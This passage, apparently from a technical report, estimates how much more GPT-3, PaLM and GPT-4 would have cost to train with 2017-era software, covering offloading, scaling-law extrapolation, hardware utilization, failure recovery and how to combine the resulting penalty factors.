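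These figures assume that everything fits in memory, which is doubtful. Microsoft's 180-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on V100s when it used only pipeline and data parallelism. To free GPU memory, a developer could move the stored stage inputs to the server's main memory. *ZeRO-Infinity* estimates that, for a model as wide as GPT-3, a connection of about 3 GB/s per GPU is enough to do this at over 80% efficiency.

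A 2017 team would have had to split the batch into pieces anyway, because recomputing one layer's activations takes about 3 GB of memory per sequence. The only new step would have been to start each piece before the previous one finished.

### Weights streamed from main memory

Another option is to store the model in the server's main memory and load each layer onto the GPU when it is needed. *ZeRO-Infinity* describes a V100 server with 16 GPUs, 1.5 TB of main memory and 28 TB of solid-state storage. One GPU can read from main memory at 12 GB/s, but when all 16 do so at once, each gets only 3 GB/s.

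GPT-3's 2.8 TB don't fit in 1.5 TB of main memory. Plain data parallelism would raise the total to 45 TB per server, because each of the 16 GPUs would keep its own copy outside the GPU. *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) points out that combining offloading with data parallelism in this way also multiplies data traffic. The 16 GPUs would have to share one copy, with the weights and gradients (0.7 TB) in main memory and the optimizer data (2.1 TB) in solid-state storage. The stored layer inputs of all 16 GPUs add about 0.5 TB, which still fits.

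In each step, a GPU loads all the weights three times, for the forward pass, the recomputation and the backward pass, and writes out the gradients once. That is 1.4 TB, which takes 467 seconds at 3 GB/s. The arithmetic for one sequence takes only 87 seconds. To keep a GPU busy, the program has to run about six sequences through each layer before it loads the next one. GPT-3's batch has enough sequences to do this on 256 GPUs, or 16 servers. One step then consists of:

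| Part of the step | Amount per GPU or server | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6.1 sequences per GPU | 533 seconds |
| Moving weights and gradients | 1.4 TB per GPU at 3 GB/s | 467 seconds |
| Reading and writing optimizer data | 4.2 TB per server at 25 GB/s | 168 seconds |
| Exchanging gradients between servers | 0.7 TB per server at 100 GB/s | 7 seconds |

The gradient exchange is a small part of the total, and would still be small on a network a tenth as fast. If the program moves the weights while it computes, a step would take about 708 seconds. GPT-3 needs about 94,000 steps, so the run would last 2.1 years and cost 1.3 times as much as the real one. If the program can't do both at once, the run would last 3.5 years and cost 2.2 times as much.

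Adding GPUs would hardly shorten the run. With 1,562 GPUs and one sequence each, the arithmetic takes 87 seconds per step, but moving the weights still takes 467 seconds. The run would last 1.9 years instead of 2.1, at more than seven times the real cost. *ZeRO-Infinity* removes this bottleneck by sharding the weights. Each GPU loads a different sixteenth of them and passes it to the others over the server's fast internal links. Together the GPUs read at 48 GB/s, so moving the weights and gradients takes 29 seconds.

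None of this was standard software in 2017. Ren and colleagues report that nearly all earlier programs that used main memory targeted image models with fewer than 500 million parameters, and that most ran on a single GPU. Rajbhandari and colleagues note that transfers could take up to half the training time. A 2017 team would have had to write most of the program itself, for a server with unusually large and fast storage.

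### A smaller model trained for longer

A developer could also give up on GPT-3's size and train a model that fits on one GPU with much more text. This is a same-result comparison, so it needs a way to predict how good the smaller model would be. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

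**loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses the usual rounded constants: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the most that 32 GB can hold without activations, the calculation is:

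- GPT-3's predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002
- Loss from the smaller model's size: 406.4 ÷ (2 × 10⁹)^0.34 = 0.280
- Loss left for limited data: 2.002 − 1.69 − 0.280 = 0.033 (0.0326 before rounding)
- Tokens needed: (410.7 ÷ 0.0326)^(1 ÷ 0.28) = 4.4 × 10¹⁴
- Training compute: 6 × 2 × 10⁹ × 4.4 × 10¹⁴ = 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 17 times GPT-3's compute, or about $89 million at the same speed and rental price. With at most 1,562 GPUs sharing a batch, the run would last more than four years. It would also need about 1,500 times as many tokens as GPT-3 used. OpenAI's filtered datasets contained about 500 billion tokens, so the run would go through all of them almost 900 times. The formula, however, describes training on mostly fresh text.

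The result is far outside the range in which anyone has tested the formula. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, used 1.4 trillion tokens, about a three-hundredth of this amount. That is 20 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model would need about 220,000. Developers now train small models well beyond 20 tokens per parameter because they are cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but they don't come close to 220,000.

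*Skaling* (2026) found that, on one large set of runs, the formula's errors were about 2.6 times as large beyond the fitted range of data as within it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs grows. An error of only 0.01 in the loss left for limited data, or half a percent of the total loss, would put the answer anywhere from 1.7 × 10¹⁴ to 1.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.

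Rounding the constants is alone enough to change the conclusion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, recovered more precise values from the original work (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849). With these, GPT-3's predicted loss is 1.9765, while a 2-billion-parameter model can't get below 1.9779 even with infinite data. A 1.4-billion-parameter model, about the largest that fitted on a V100 in practice, never reaches GPT-3's loss with either set of constants.

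For somewhat larger models, the two versions of the formula largely agree:

| Parameters | Tokens needed to match GPT-3's predicted loss | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4.4 × 10¹⁴, or impossible | 17, or impossible |
| 8 billion | 2.6 to 4.0 trillion | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 16 billion | 1.1 to 1.4 trillion | 0.3 to 0.4 |

GPT-3 was much larger than it needed to be for its predicted loss. An 8-billion-parameter model needs only about five V100s per copy. Even if just one of the five worked at a time, training it to that loss would cost about two to three times as much as the real GPT-3 run. With tensor parallelism inside a single server, a 16-billion-parameter model could reach the same loss for less than GPT-3 cost.

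OpenAI still didn't know this in 2020. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the earlier scaling research relied on runs that had not finished improving, which biased it toward large models trained on too little text. The smaller models would also have needed two to eight times as much text as OpenAI had filtered. The formula predicts only loss, so a model that matches GPT-3's loss might still do worse at particular tasks.

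### When the run would not have happened

Memory alone rarely makes a training run impossible, because a developer can almost always use less of it by training for longer. Lamy-Poirier argues that the real limits on large models are cost and training time. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 on a single V100 would take about 288 years, even if the whole model fit in the GPU's memory.

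A price is therefore a sensible answer only if the run would finish within a useful time. For GPT-3, a pipeline with micro-batches meets this condition. On 880 GPUs, it would cost 1.6 times as much as the real run and finish in under nine months, provided the team solved the memory problem. The strict 2017 version, without micro-batches, does not meet it, because the run would take 3.6 years on 10,000 GPUs. Few developers would pay $470 million for that when better chips or a few weeks of programming would make the run much cheaper, so realistically nobody would have trained GPT-3 with that software. The same goes for the 2-billion-parameter model, which may not match GPT-3 at any price.

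Streaming the weights falls in between. It would cost an affordable $7 million to $12 million, but it would take two to three and a half years, which is longer than most developers would wait. NVIDIA released the A100 three years after the V100, so a team that started in 2017 might have done better to wait for newer chips.

PaLM's 540 billion parameters need 8.6 TB of memory. If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is right, GPT-4 needs 28.8 TB, or at least 360 A100s with 80 GB each. If only one GPU in every 360 worked at a time, GPT-4's reported training time of 90 to 100 days would become about 90 to 100 years.

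## Hardware utilization, communication and lost time

Even when a model is split well across thousands of chips, the chips are never fully busy. They wait for data from one another and for the slowest machine in the cluster, and all of them stop when one fails. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) reflects the waiting but usually not the stops, so a full estimate of the cost of training with 2017 software must include both.

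### MFU from 2020 to 2026

Developers have published MFU, or figures from which it can be calculated, for several large runs since GPT-3 and PaLM. *OPT* (2022) gives the speed of Meta's replication of GPT-3. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of ByteDance's training software on a model the size of GPT-3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a mixture-of-experts model from the AI company Reflection.

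| Run | Year | Chips | MFU | Useful TFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100s, perhaps 10,000 | 20% | 25 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | 127 |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | 992 A100s | up to 47% (calculated) | up to 147 |
| MegaScale test | 2024 | 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation | 55% | 172 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | up to 16,384 H100s | 38% to 43% | 376 to 425 |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 B300s | 21% | 473 |

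MFU rose after GPT-3 and then stopped rising. Each of Beam's B300s did 19 times as much useful work per second as each of GPT-3's V100s. The B300's peak 16-bit speed is 18 times the V100's, so faster chips account for nearly all of that gain.

### Why these percentages are hard to compare

MFU depends on which operations the developer counts. Google's formula includes attention, the comparison of tokens with one another, and Hagemann and colleagues follow it. Reflection leaves attention out, which makes little difference for Beam because attention was only about 2% of the total. The choice makes a large difference for Hu's 8-billion-parameter model, which trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The 16-bit run's MFU was 44% with attention counted and would have been 34% without it.

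Number formats cause even larger differences in MFU. Hu's fastest four-bit run reached 88% of the chip's 16-bit peak but 22% of its four-bit peak. In such runs, MFU measured against the 16-bit peak can exceed 100%.

The advertised peak may also be wrong for a particular machine. *LLMQ* (2025), a project on training with consumer GPUs, measured 270 TFLOP/s for one large matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's L40S, three quarters of the advertised 362. The same test on an RTX 5060 Ti reached 108% of the supposed peak. Some developers include recomputed activations in MFU, by mistake or by choice. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), including them raised one job's reported MFU from 26% to 33%, although the job ran no faster.

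The type of model matters most for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters per token. The chips must still store all the parameters, exchange their gradients and update them. Tao and colleagues found that in their early software, adding experts slowed training even though the useful work per token barely changed. Beam's 21% utilization therefore doesn't show that software has become worse since PaLM. Tao and colleagues later reached 858 useful TFLOP/s per B300 with a 1.2-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. That is 38% of the 16-bit peak, but they used 8-bit arithmetic, which has a higher peak.

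Small runs can have low MFU too. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21% on at most 512 GPUs, with peaks of 31%. In a later phase on 64 GPUs, more complicated data processing and masking reduced MFU to about 8%.

### Twenty times or two times

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that software improvements could make training about 20 times as efficient on fixed hardware if the first version was careless enough. Byrnes guesses that a further factor of perhaps 3 is possible once engineers have made the easy improvements, but reports having no experience training language models.

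A commenter on an earlier version of the essay estimated the gain at about 2 times instead, citing large training efforts from 2019 to 2025 whose MFU ranged from 30% to 55%. The commenter argued that software can't have made training 20 times as efficient if MFU varied by less than a factor of two in six years.

The list left out GPT-3, whose 20% MFU would widen the range to a factor of 2.8. But the main problem is that the two numbers measure different things. The commenter compared each year's best software on that year's chips and clusters, while Byrnes compared careless and careful software on the same chips. MFU can stay flat for years while software improves a great deal, if newer chips and larger clusters keep getting harder to use. The commenter made a similar point, describing most of the work as keeping up with communication overhead, and Byrnes accepted it in the revised essay.

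Only the fixed-hardware question matters for the cost of GPT-3 with 2017 software, and flat MFU is weak evidence that the gain there was small. Byrnes's guess of a 20-fold gain is still hard to reach through MFU alone, because a run that ended at 55% would have to start below 3%. The guess also includes lower-precision arithmetic, which this report counts separately.

### How faster chips and larger clusters lower MFU

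*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama training on A100s and H100s, using the best way to split the model on each. On the same workload, MFU fell from 60% on A100s to 41% on H100s. The H100 does arithmetic more than three times as fast, but its links to other GPUs in the same server are only 1.5 times as fast, so communication takes up more of each step. Training still ran about 2.2 times as fast per GPU on H100s, but software would have had to improve by a further factor of about 1.5 to keep MFU at 60%.

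Adding GPUs has a similar effect. Fernandez and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with sharding alone, giving each GPU the same amount of text at every cluster size. The GPUs collect each layer's weights by passing data around a ring. This takes longer as the ring grows, but the arithmetic on each GPU takes the same time. Above 128 H100s, the GPUs finished their arithmetic before the next weights arrived. Going from 128 to 2,048 GPUs reduced speed per GPU by 37%, but power use per GPU by only 6%.

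Adding tensor parallelism made the 2,048-GPU run 53% faster. With both changes, each GPU runs at about 96% of its speed on 128 GPUs (0.63 × 1.53), so comparing only MFU before and after would show almost no progress.

The loss is larger when the batch size stays fixed, because each GPU then gets less text as the cluster grows. With a batch of 32 sequences, MFU fell from 40% on two servers to less than 15% on 32 servers. Jiang and colleagues measured a smaller drop with a batch of 6,144 sequences. As the cluster grew from 3,072 to 12,288 GPUs, MFU fell from 48.7% to 41.2% with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and from 59.1% to 55.2% with ByteDance's MegaScale.

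Large clusters also amplify small delays, because every GPU waits for the slowest one. Jiang and colleagues found that about 0.5% of their machines were much slower than the rest, with some taking 10% longer for the same computation. Removing these machines raised MFU by about 0.7 percentage points. Python, the language that controls the training program, frees unused memory at irregular moments, which can delay one GPU and therefore all the others. Reflection turned off this automatic freeing and made every process free its memory at the same time, once every 50 steps.

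Some of these problems are very hard to predict. In Beam's training, a kernel that rescales activations occupied so many of each GPU's processors that communication had to wait. Replacing that kernel shortened each step by 10%.

### Newer software on the same chips

Tests on fixed hardware give the most direct evidence about software.

| Change in software | Chips | MFU before | MFU after | Speedup |
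|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA updates during 2024, 16-bit | 128 H100s | 34% | 54% | 1.6 |
| NVIDIA updates during 2024, 8-bit | 128 H100s | 29.5% | 39.5% | 1.3 |
| Megatron-LM to MegaScale | 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation | 41.2% | 55.2% | 1.3 |
| ATTUNE on Llama 3.1 70B | 64 H100s | 36.4% | 46.0% | 1.3 |
| ATTUNE on Nemotron-3-Nano | 8 H100s | 33.4% | 35.8% | 1.1 |
| ATTUNE on Mixtral-8x22B | 128 H100s | 26.3% | 26.3% | 1.0 |
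| ATTUNE on MiniMax-M2 | 64 B200s | 3.2% | 8.5% | 2.6 |

The first two rows come from Patel and Nishball, who used a model of GPT-3's size. They attribute the gain to better fused kernels and to communication routines that use fewer of each GPU's processors, among other changes. The H100 had already been in mass use for a year when the test began. Progress then slowed, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which needs much simpler parallelism, ran only slightly faster in April 2025 than in November 2024.

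Not all of MegaScale's gain comes from systems engineering. Jiang and colleagues added their changes one at a time on 256 GPUs:

| Change | MFU afterwards |
|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 47.7% |
| Parallel attention and feedforward parts, attention limited to nearby tokens | 53.3% |
| Communication hidden behind arithmetic | 59.5% |
| Better kernels | 61.2% |
| Faster data loading and other fixes | 62.3% |
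| A different optimizer with three times the batch size | 65.3% |

The changes to the model and the optimizer affect what the model learns, although Jiang and colleagues found similar losses in tests on a smaller model. Without those changes, the gain is 62.3 ÷ 53.3, or 1.17 times, about half of the total on a logarithmic scale. A comparison that holds the training run fixed should use 1.17.

The speedup from ATTUNE, Fan and colleagues' tuning agent, depended heavily on the starting setup. ATTUNE made four setups that NVIDIA had already tuned for the same type of GPU 7% to 26% faster. The MiniMax-M2 setup was meant for reinforcement learning on 128 GPUs and kept its optimizer data in the servers' main memory. ATTUNE moved that data back to the GPUs and split the model differently, which made training 2.6 times as fast. On Amazon's own jobs, which its engineers had tuned by hand, the speedup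 averaged 1.7 times and reached 3.9 times.

Some setups therefore did start below 5% MFU, as Byrnes assumed, but the largest gain on fixed hardware is a factor of 3.9, far short of 20. The slow setups were slow because they suited a different task or cluster, and GPT-3's engineers would have tuned whatever software they had for their own task and cluster.

### Failures and restarts

In ordinary large-scale training, all chips must finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken GPU stops the whole run. To limit the damage, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and optimizer data. For GPT-3, this is about 2.1 TB at 12 bytes per parameter. After a failure, the developer has to:

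1. notice that the run has stopped and find the faulty machine
2. replace it and start the program on every GPU
3. load the last checkpoint
4. repeat the steps completed since that checkpoint

Beam is the best-documented example. Its main training run took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, and only 77% of that time went into steps that contributed to the final model. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, and the other 3.3 lost days went to 103 recoveries, which averaged about 47 minutes each. The median time from a failure to the next training step was only 9.7 minutes, so most of the recovery time came from repeated steps and a few longer outages.

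After each restart, the run also typically took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed, and 19 times it crashed again before it had fully recovered. These slow warm-ups reduced average MFU from 21% to 18%. Restarts and warm-ups together made Beam cost about 1.4 times as much as its steady MFU implies, not counting the days when Reflection used the cluster for something else.

Reflection adjusted its alerts, checkpoint schedule and detection of faulty hardware for the last fifth of the training steps. The productive share of time rose from 73% to 92%, so these changes alone made training about 1.26 times as fast on the same chips.

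Other runs had very different losses:

| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Time lost per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 13 hours | about 7 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 2.8 hours | under 17 minutes |
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | about 47 minutes |

*OPT* reports at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes a run that should have taken about 25 days but took about 57. This fits OPT-175B, because 992 A100s at OPT's top speed would do GPT-3's training compute in 25 days. If it is the same run, OPT-175B's useful progress averaged only about 21% of peak over the 57 days, less than half its published speed. Hardware caused some of the delay, but the loss also diverged several times, and Meta had to go back to earlier checkpoints.

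Llama 3's training had 466 interruptions in 54 days, but more than 90% of the time went into useful training. Automated tools handled all but three of the interruptions. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. The share was also 78% in a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). The hardest faults to find in that job were silent numerical errors. Engineers traced 37 interruptions to seven machines, and some investigations took several days.

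To recover quickly from failures, MegaScale has each GPU copy its data to the server's main memory in a few seconds and continue training while another process writes the copy to permanent storage. Detecting and diagnosing a failure takes less than 10 minutes on average, and the run regains its lost progress within another 15 minutes.

Starting the program was also slow. On 2,048 GPUs, Megatron-LM needed 1,047 seconds just to set up the groups of GPUs that communicate with one another. Replacing a slow central database cut this to 361 seconds. The remaining time was mostly spent making all GPUs wait for one another after each group was ready. This wait grows with the square of the number of GPUs, so 10,000 GPUs would need about 2.4 hours for every start. After Jiang and colleagues removed most of the waiting, a start took less than 30 seconds.

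A simple formula gives the effect of failures on cost:

**cost factor = 1 + number of GPUs × hours lost per failure ÷ average hours between failures of one GPU**

Llama 3's unexpected interruptions correspond to one failure per roughly 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the factors are:

| Hours lost per failure | 1,000 GPUs | 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

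Slow recovery adds little to the cost on 1,000 GPUs but doubles it on 10,000. But failure rates vary a lot. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta, or about one failure per 8,000 GPU-hours. No comparable figure exists for GPT-3's V100s.

### The penalty for 2017 software

With 2017 software, waiting and lost time would probably have multiplied the cost of a GPT-3-sized run on thousands of chips by a further 1.2 to 2.7. This factor excludes the penalties for 32-bit arithmetic, missing fused kernels and idle pipeline stages.

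Waiting and poor tuning account for a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. The lower end is what GPT-3 would lose if its GPUs stopped computing while they exchanged gradients:

- Gradients per GPU, with 96 GPUs per copy of the model: 1.75 × 10¹¹ ÷ 96 × 2 bytes = 3.6 GB
- Data each GPU sends to average them: about 7.3 GB
- Time at 6.25 GB/s per GPU, the speed of the V100 cluster that Shoeybi and colleagues used: 1.2 seconds
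- Length of a training step on 10,000 GPUs: 13.6 seconds
- Extra time: up to 9%

The upper end comes from the larger gains on fixed hardware, which were 1.5 times from tensor parallelism on 2,048 GPUs and 1.6 times from a year of NVIDIA's updates. Those gains include some fused kernels and better model splitting, so using them in full would count part of the saving twice. GPT-3 probably belongs near the lower end because OpenAI's software reached only 20% MFU, so it had less efficiency to lose than the systems in these tests.

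Time lost to failures would have raised the cost of training GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs by a factor of 1.1 to 1.8. A team with 2017 tools might have lost one to five hours per failure. With a failure every five hours of running, that makes the run 1.2 to 2.0 times as expensive as one without failures. OPT-175B lost more than five hours per restart, but a team facing failures this often would soon have automated part of the restart work. The real GPT-3 run must have lost some time too. Assuming it lost half an hour per failure, it was 1.1 times as expensive as a run without failures, and dividing 1.2 and 2.0 by 1.1 gives the range of 1.1 to 1.8.

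On 2,000 GPUs, the lost-time factor would be at most about 1.2, and the total penalty would be 1.1 to 1.8. The penalty for PaLM is also smaller, because its real run may already have taken up to 1.7 times as long as its MFU implies.

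## Combining the factors into estimates for GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4

With 2017 software, GPT-3 would probably have cost about $23 million to train on V100s instead of $5.3 million, and the run would have taken about two years. The central estimates are $21 million instead of $12 million for PaLM, and $190 million instead of $60 million to $84 million for GPT-4. Nobody has published such figures, so every cost with 2017 software below is a calculation, and the ones for GPT-4 start from leaked numbers.

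### Why the penalties don't multiply

Multiplying the separate penalties for lost precision, fusion, parallelism and reliability would give the correct combined penalty only if each change slowed the whole training step by the same factor regardless of the other changes.

A 100-millisecond training step might spend 60 milliseconds on matrix multiplication and 40 on simple operations limited by memory bandwidth, which is close to the split Ivanov and colleagues measured for BERT. We assume that losing fused kernels makes the simple operations take 1.5 times as long. Losing 16-bit arithmetic makes matrix multiplication take 4 times as long and the simple operations twice as long, because they move twice as many bytes.

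| Software | Matrix multiplication | Simple operations | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| With both | 60 ms | 40 ms | 100 ms |
| Without fusion | 60 ms | 60 ms | 120 ms |
| Without 16-bit arithmetic | 240 ms | 80 ms | 320 ms |
| Without either | 240 ms | 120 ms | 360 ms |

The combined slowdown is 3.6 times. This is less than the product of the separate penalties (1.2 × 3.2 = 3.84) because fusion doesn't speed up matrix multiplication, which takes up most of each training step without 16-bit arithmetic.

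The credit for each method also depends on the order of removal. Removing fusion first adds 20 ms, and then removing 16-bit arithmetic adds another 240. In the opposite order, removing 16-bit arithmetic adds 220 ms and removing fusion adds 40. Neither order is more correct. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each method's contribution over all possible orders. That gives fusion 30 ms and 16-bit arithmetic 230 ms, which add up to the full 260. Factors multiply, so they are averaged with the geometric mean, which gives 1.16 for fusion and 3.10 for 16-bit arithmetic, with a product of 3.6. Four methods can be removed in 24 orders, but an engineer needs to time only 16 combinations of software to cover them all.

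Multiplying the separate slowdowns can also give a figure that is much too low. Losing 16-bit arithmetic alone would slow GPT-3's run about 2.5 times. Letting only one GPU in 88 work at a time would slow it about 41 times, if the busy GPU does 52 TFLOP/s of useful work. The product is about 100, but both changes together would slow the run about 216 times. The product is too low because OpenAI's GPUs spent much of their time waiting, so slower arithmetic alone would have slowed the run relatively little, whereas a GPU that never waits for others loses four fifths of its speed when it switches to FP32.

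Some methods work only in combination. Hagemann and colleagues found that without FlashAttention, every model they tested above 13 billion parameters had to recompute its activations to fit in memory. Removing FlashAttention from such a model therefore brings back recomputation, which increases the arithmetic by as much as a third. If the developer already uses recomputation for another reason, removing FlashAttention raises the training cost by less.

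Published gains usually come from adding improvements in a single order. Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, improved their training software one change at a time on an AMD supercomputer. A better way of splitting the model improved performance by 13% to 45%, mostly by reducing communication. Tuning the matrix multiplications then saved 2% to 4%, and hiding communication behind arithmetic shortened the largest model's training step by 22%. Hiding communication would probably have gained more if they had done it first, because there would have been more communication to hide. The gains also differed greatly between models. For a model with 320 billion parameters, tuning the matrix multiplications cut computing time from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds, because one type of multiplication had been running at 6% of the chip's peak.

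### The procedure

It is safer to rebuild the training time from its parts:

1. Divide the time per sequence into matrix multiplication, simple operations and waiting.
2. Work out how long each part would take with the older software on the same chip.
3. Add the parts. If the program moves data while it computes, count only the longer of the two.
4. Multiply by the pipeline's idle factor, (m + p − 1) ÷ m, for p stages and m micro-batches.
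5. Multiply by the lost-time factor for failures.
6. Convert the result into chip-hours and multiply by the price.

Idle time is a multiplier, not a fixed number of seconds, because an idle slot lasts as long as a working one and slower arithmetic lengthens both. Failures are also a multiplier, since a run that takes twice as long has twice as many.

The idle factor in step 4 can also depend on choices made in step 2. Narayanan and colleagues found that larger micro-batches made a GPU up to 1.3 times as fast. But if GPT-3 ran on 880 GPUs with two sequences per micro-batch instead of one, the number of micro-batches would fall from 156 to 78 and the idle factor would rise from 1.6 to 2.1, which would cancel the whole gain. Their interleaved schedule, which reduces idle time by giving each GPU several separate groups of layers, would not help, because a 32 GB V100 has room for only one of GPT-3's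 layers.

### GPT-3 in full

At the speed that OpenAI reported, one sequence of 2,048 tokens took 87.4 GPU-seconds. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of this time, so the first column below is an estimate:

| GPU-seconds per sequence | Real run | FP32 with later parallelism | 2017 software, before idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 35 | 203 | 203 |
| Simple operations | 6 | 12 | 30 |
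| Waiting and everything else | 46 | 0 to 46 | counted separately |
| **Total** | **87** | **215 to 261** | **233** |

The estimate assumes that OpenAI recomputed all activations, so each sequence took 2.87 × 10¹⁵ operations. At 70 TFLOP/s, a typical speed for a single V100 server, this takes 41 seconds. The 6 seconds for simple operations are a guess, but doubling them would change the final result by only about 5%.

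In FP32, the matrix multiplications would run at 14.1 TFLOP/s, or 90% of the chip's peak. Singh and colleagues reached the same share of peak with large 16-bit multiplications on an A100. The simple operations would take twice as long as before, and losing fused kernels would add another 18 seconds.

With FP32 and later parallelism, the run would cost about $13 million if all the waiting overlapped with the slower arithmetic, and $16 million if the waiting stayed at 46 seconds. The lower figure agrees with the $12 million to $14 million calculated earlier from typical FP32 speeds.

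A team with 2017 software would also need a way to split the model. Suppose it worked out how to use micro-batches and ran ten copies of GPT-3 on 88 GPUs each, losing 2.5 hours per failure:

- Working time per sequence: 233 GPU-seconds
- With idle pipeline stages: 233 × 1.56 = 363
- With lost time: 363 × 1.044 = 379
- Relative to the real run: 379 ÷ 87.4 = 4.34
- GPU-hours: 3.55 million × 4.34 = 15.4 million
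- Cost at $1.50 per GPU-hour: $23 million
- Duration on 880 GPUs: 17,500 hours, or two years

This assumes that each copy fits on its 88 GPUs, which would require moving some stored activations to the servers' main memory.

Adding GPUs would shorten the run only up to a point, because each copy of the model would get fewer micro-batches and failures would become more frequent. If each failure delayed the run by five hours, the run would be fastest on about 4,000 GPUs, where it would take 16 months and cost $70 million. On 10,000 GPUs it would take 19 months.

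Without micro-batches, only one GPU in 88 works at a time. The run would then need 700 to 830 million GPU-hours, which would cost $1.0 billion to $1.25 billion. On 10,000 GPUs it would last 8 to 9.5 years, even without failures. With five hours lost per failure, both the cost and the duration would roughly double.

### PaLM and GPT-4

*TPU v4* (2023), a paper on Google's chip, reports that PaLM sustained 57.8% hardware utilization over 50 days. If all 6,144 chips were in use for that long, PaLM took 7.4 million chip-hours. At PaLM's published speed, the computation needs only 5.5 million chip-hours, or 37 days. So about a quarter of the time produced no lasting progress, similar to the loss in Reflection's Beam run.

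The central estimate for PaLM assumes that the program stores 32-bit numbers and the chip rounds them automatically, which makes the computation take 1.4 times as long. It also doubles the time lost to failures and other interruptions:

- Computation: 5.5 million × 1.42 = 7.8 million chip-hours
- With twice the lost time: 7.8 million × 1.69 = 13 million chip-hours

A price of $1.60 per chip-hour matches the AI Index estimate of about $12 million for the real run. At that price, 13 million chip-hours would cost $21 million.

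For GPT-4, lost time needs different treatment. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the leaked details, attributes part of the low MFU to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from checkpoints. GPT-4's leaked chip-hours therefore already include lost time. The central estimate assumes 22,500 A100s and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. If each failure cost one hour in the real run, the lost-time factor was 1.45, and at two hours it would be 1.9. The increase is only 1.9 ÷ 1.45 = 1.31. Training in TF32, the A100's accelerated 32-bit mode, adds a factor of up to 2:

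- Real run: 22,500 GPUs for 95 days, or 51 million GPU-hours
- With TF32 and slower recovery: 51 million × 2 × 1.31 = 134 million GPU-hours
- Cost at $1.40 per GPU-hour: $190 million

The same repost describes pipelines of 15 stages with eight GPUs each. Without tensor parallelism, those 120 GPUs would form 120 stages, and the idle time would depend on the number of micro-batches, which is unknown. The estimates for GPT-4 therefore keep OpenAI's parallelism, and those for PaLM keep Google's.

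The low cases in the next table change only the number format, in the cheapest way each chip allows. The low case for GPT-4 assumes that TF32 slows only the matrix multiplications. The high case for GPT-3 is the 16-month run, while the high cases for PaLM and GPT-4 assume full 32-bit precision and slow recovery from failures. All figures except those for the real runs are calculated estimates of training with 2017 software.

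| Run | Chip-hours | Cost | Duration | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3, real** | 3.55 million | $5.3 million | 15 days on 10,000 V100s | 1 |
| Low | 7.9 million | $12 million | 33 days on 10,000 | 2.2 |
| Central | 15 million | $23 million | 2 years on 880 | 4.3 |
| High | 46 million | $70 million | 16 months on 4,000 | 13 |
| **PaLM, real** | 7.4 million | $12 million | 50 days on 6,144 TPU v4s | 1 |
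| Low | 7.4 million | $12 million | 50 days | 1 |
| Central | 13 million | $21 million | 3 months | 1.8 |
| High | 40 million | $64 million | 9 months | 5.4 |
| **GPT-4, real (leaked)** | 43 to 60 million | $60 million to $84 million | 90 to 100 days on 20,000 to 25,000 A100s | 1 |
| Low | 65 million | $90 million | 4 months on 20,000 | 1.5 |
| Central | 134 million | $190 million | 8 months on 22,500 | 2.6 |
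| High | 1 billion | $1.4 billion | 4.7 years on 25,000 | 17 |

GPT-4's relative costs are lower than GPT-3's partly because the GPT-4 estimates still include tensor parallelism and TF32, so the difference isn't evidence that later software mattered less for GPT-4.

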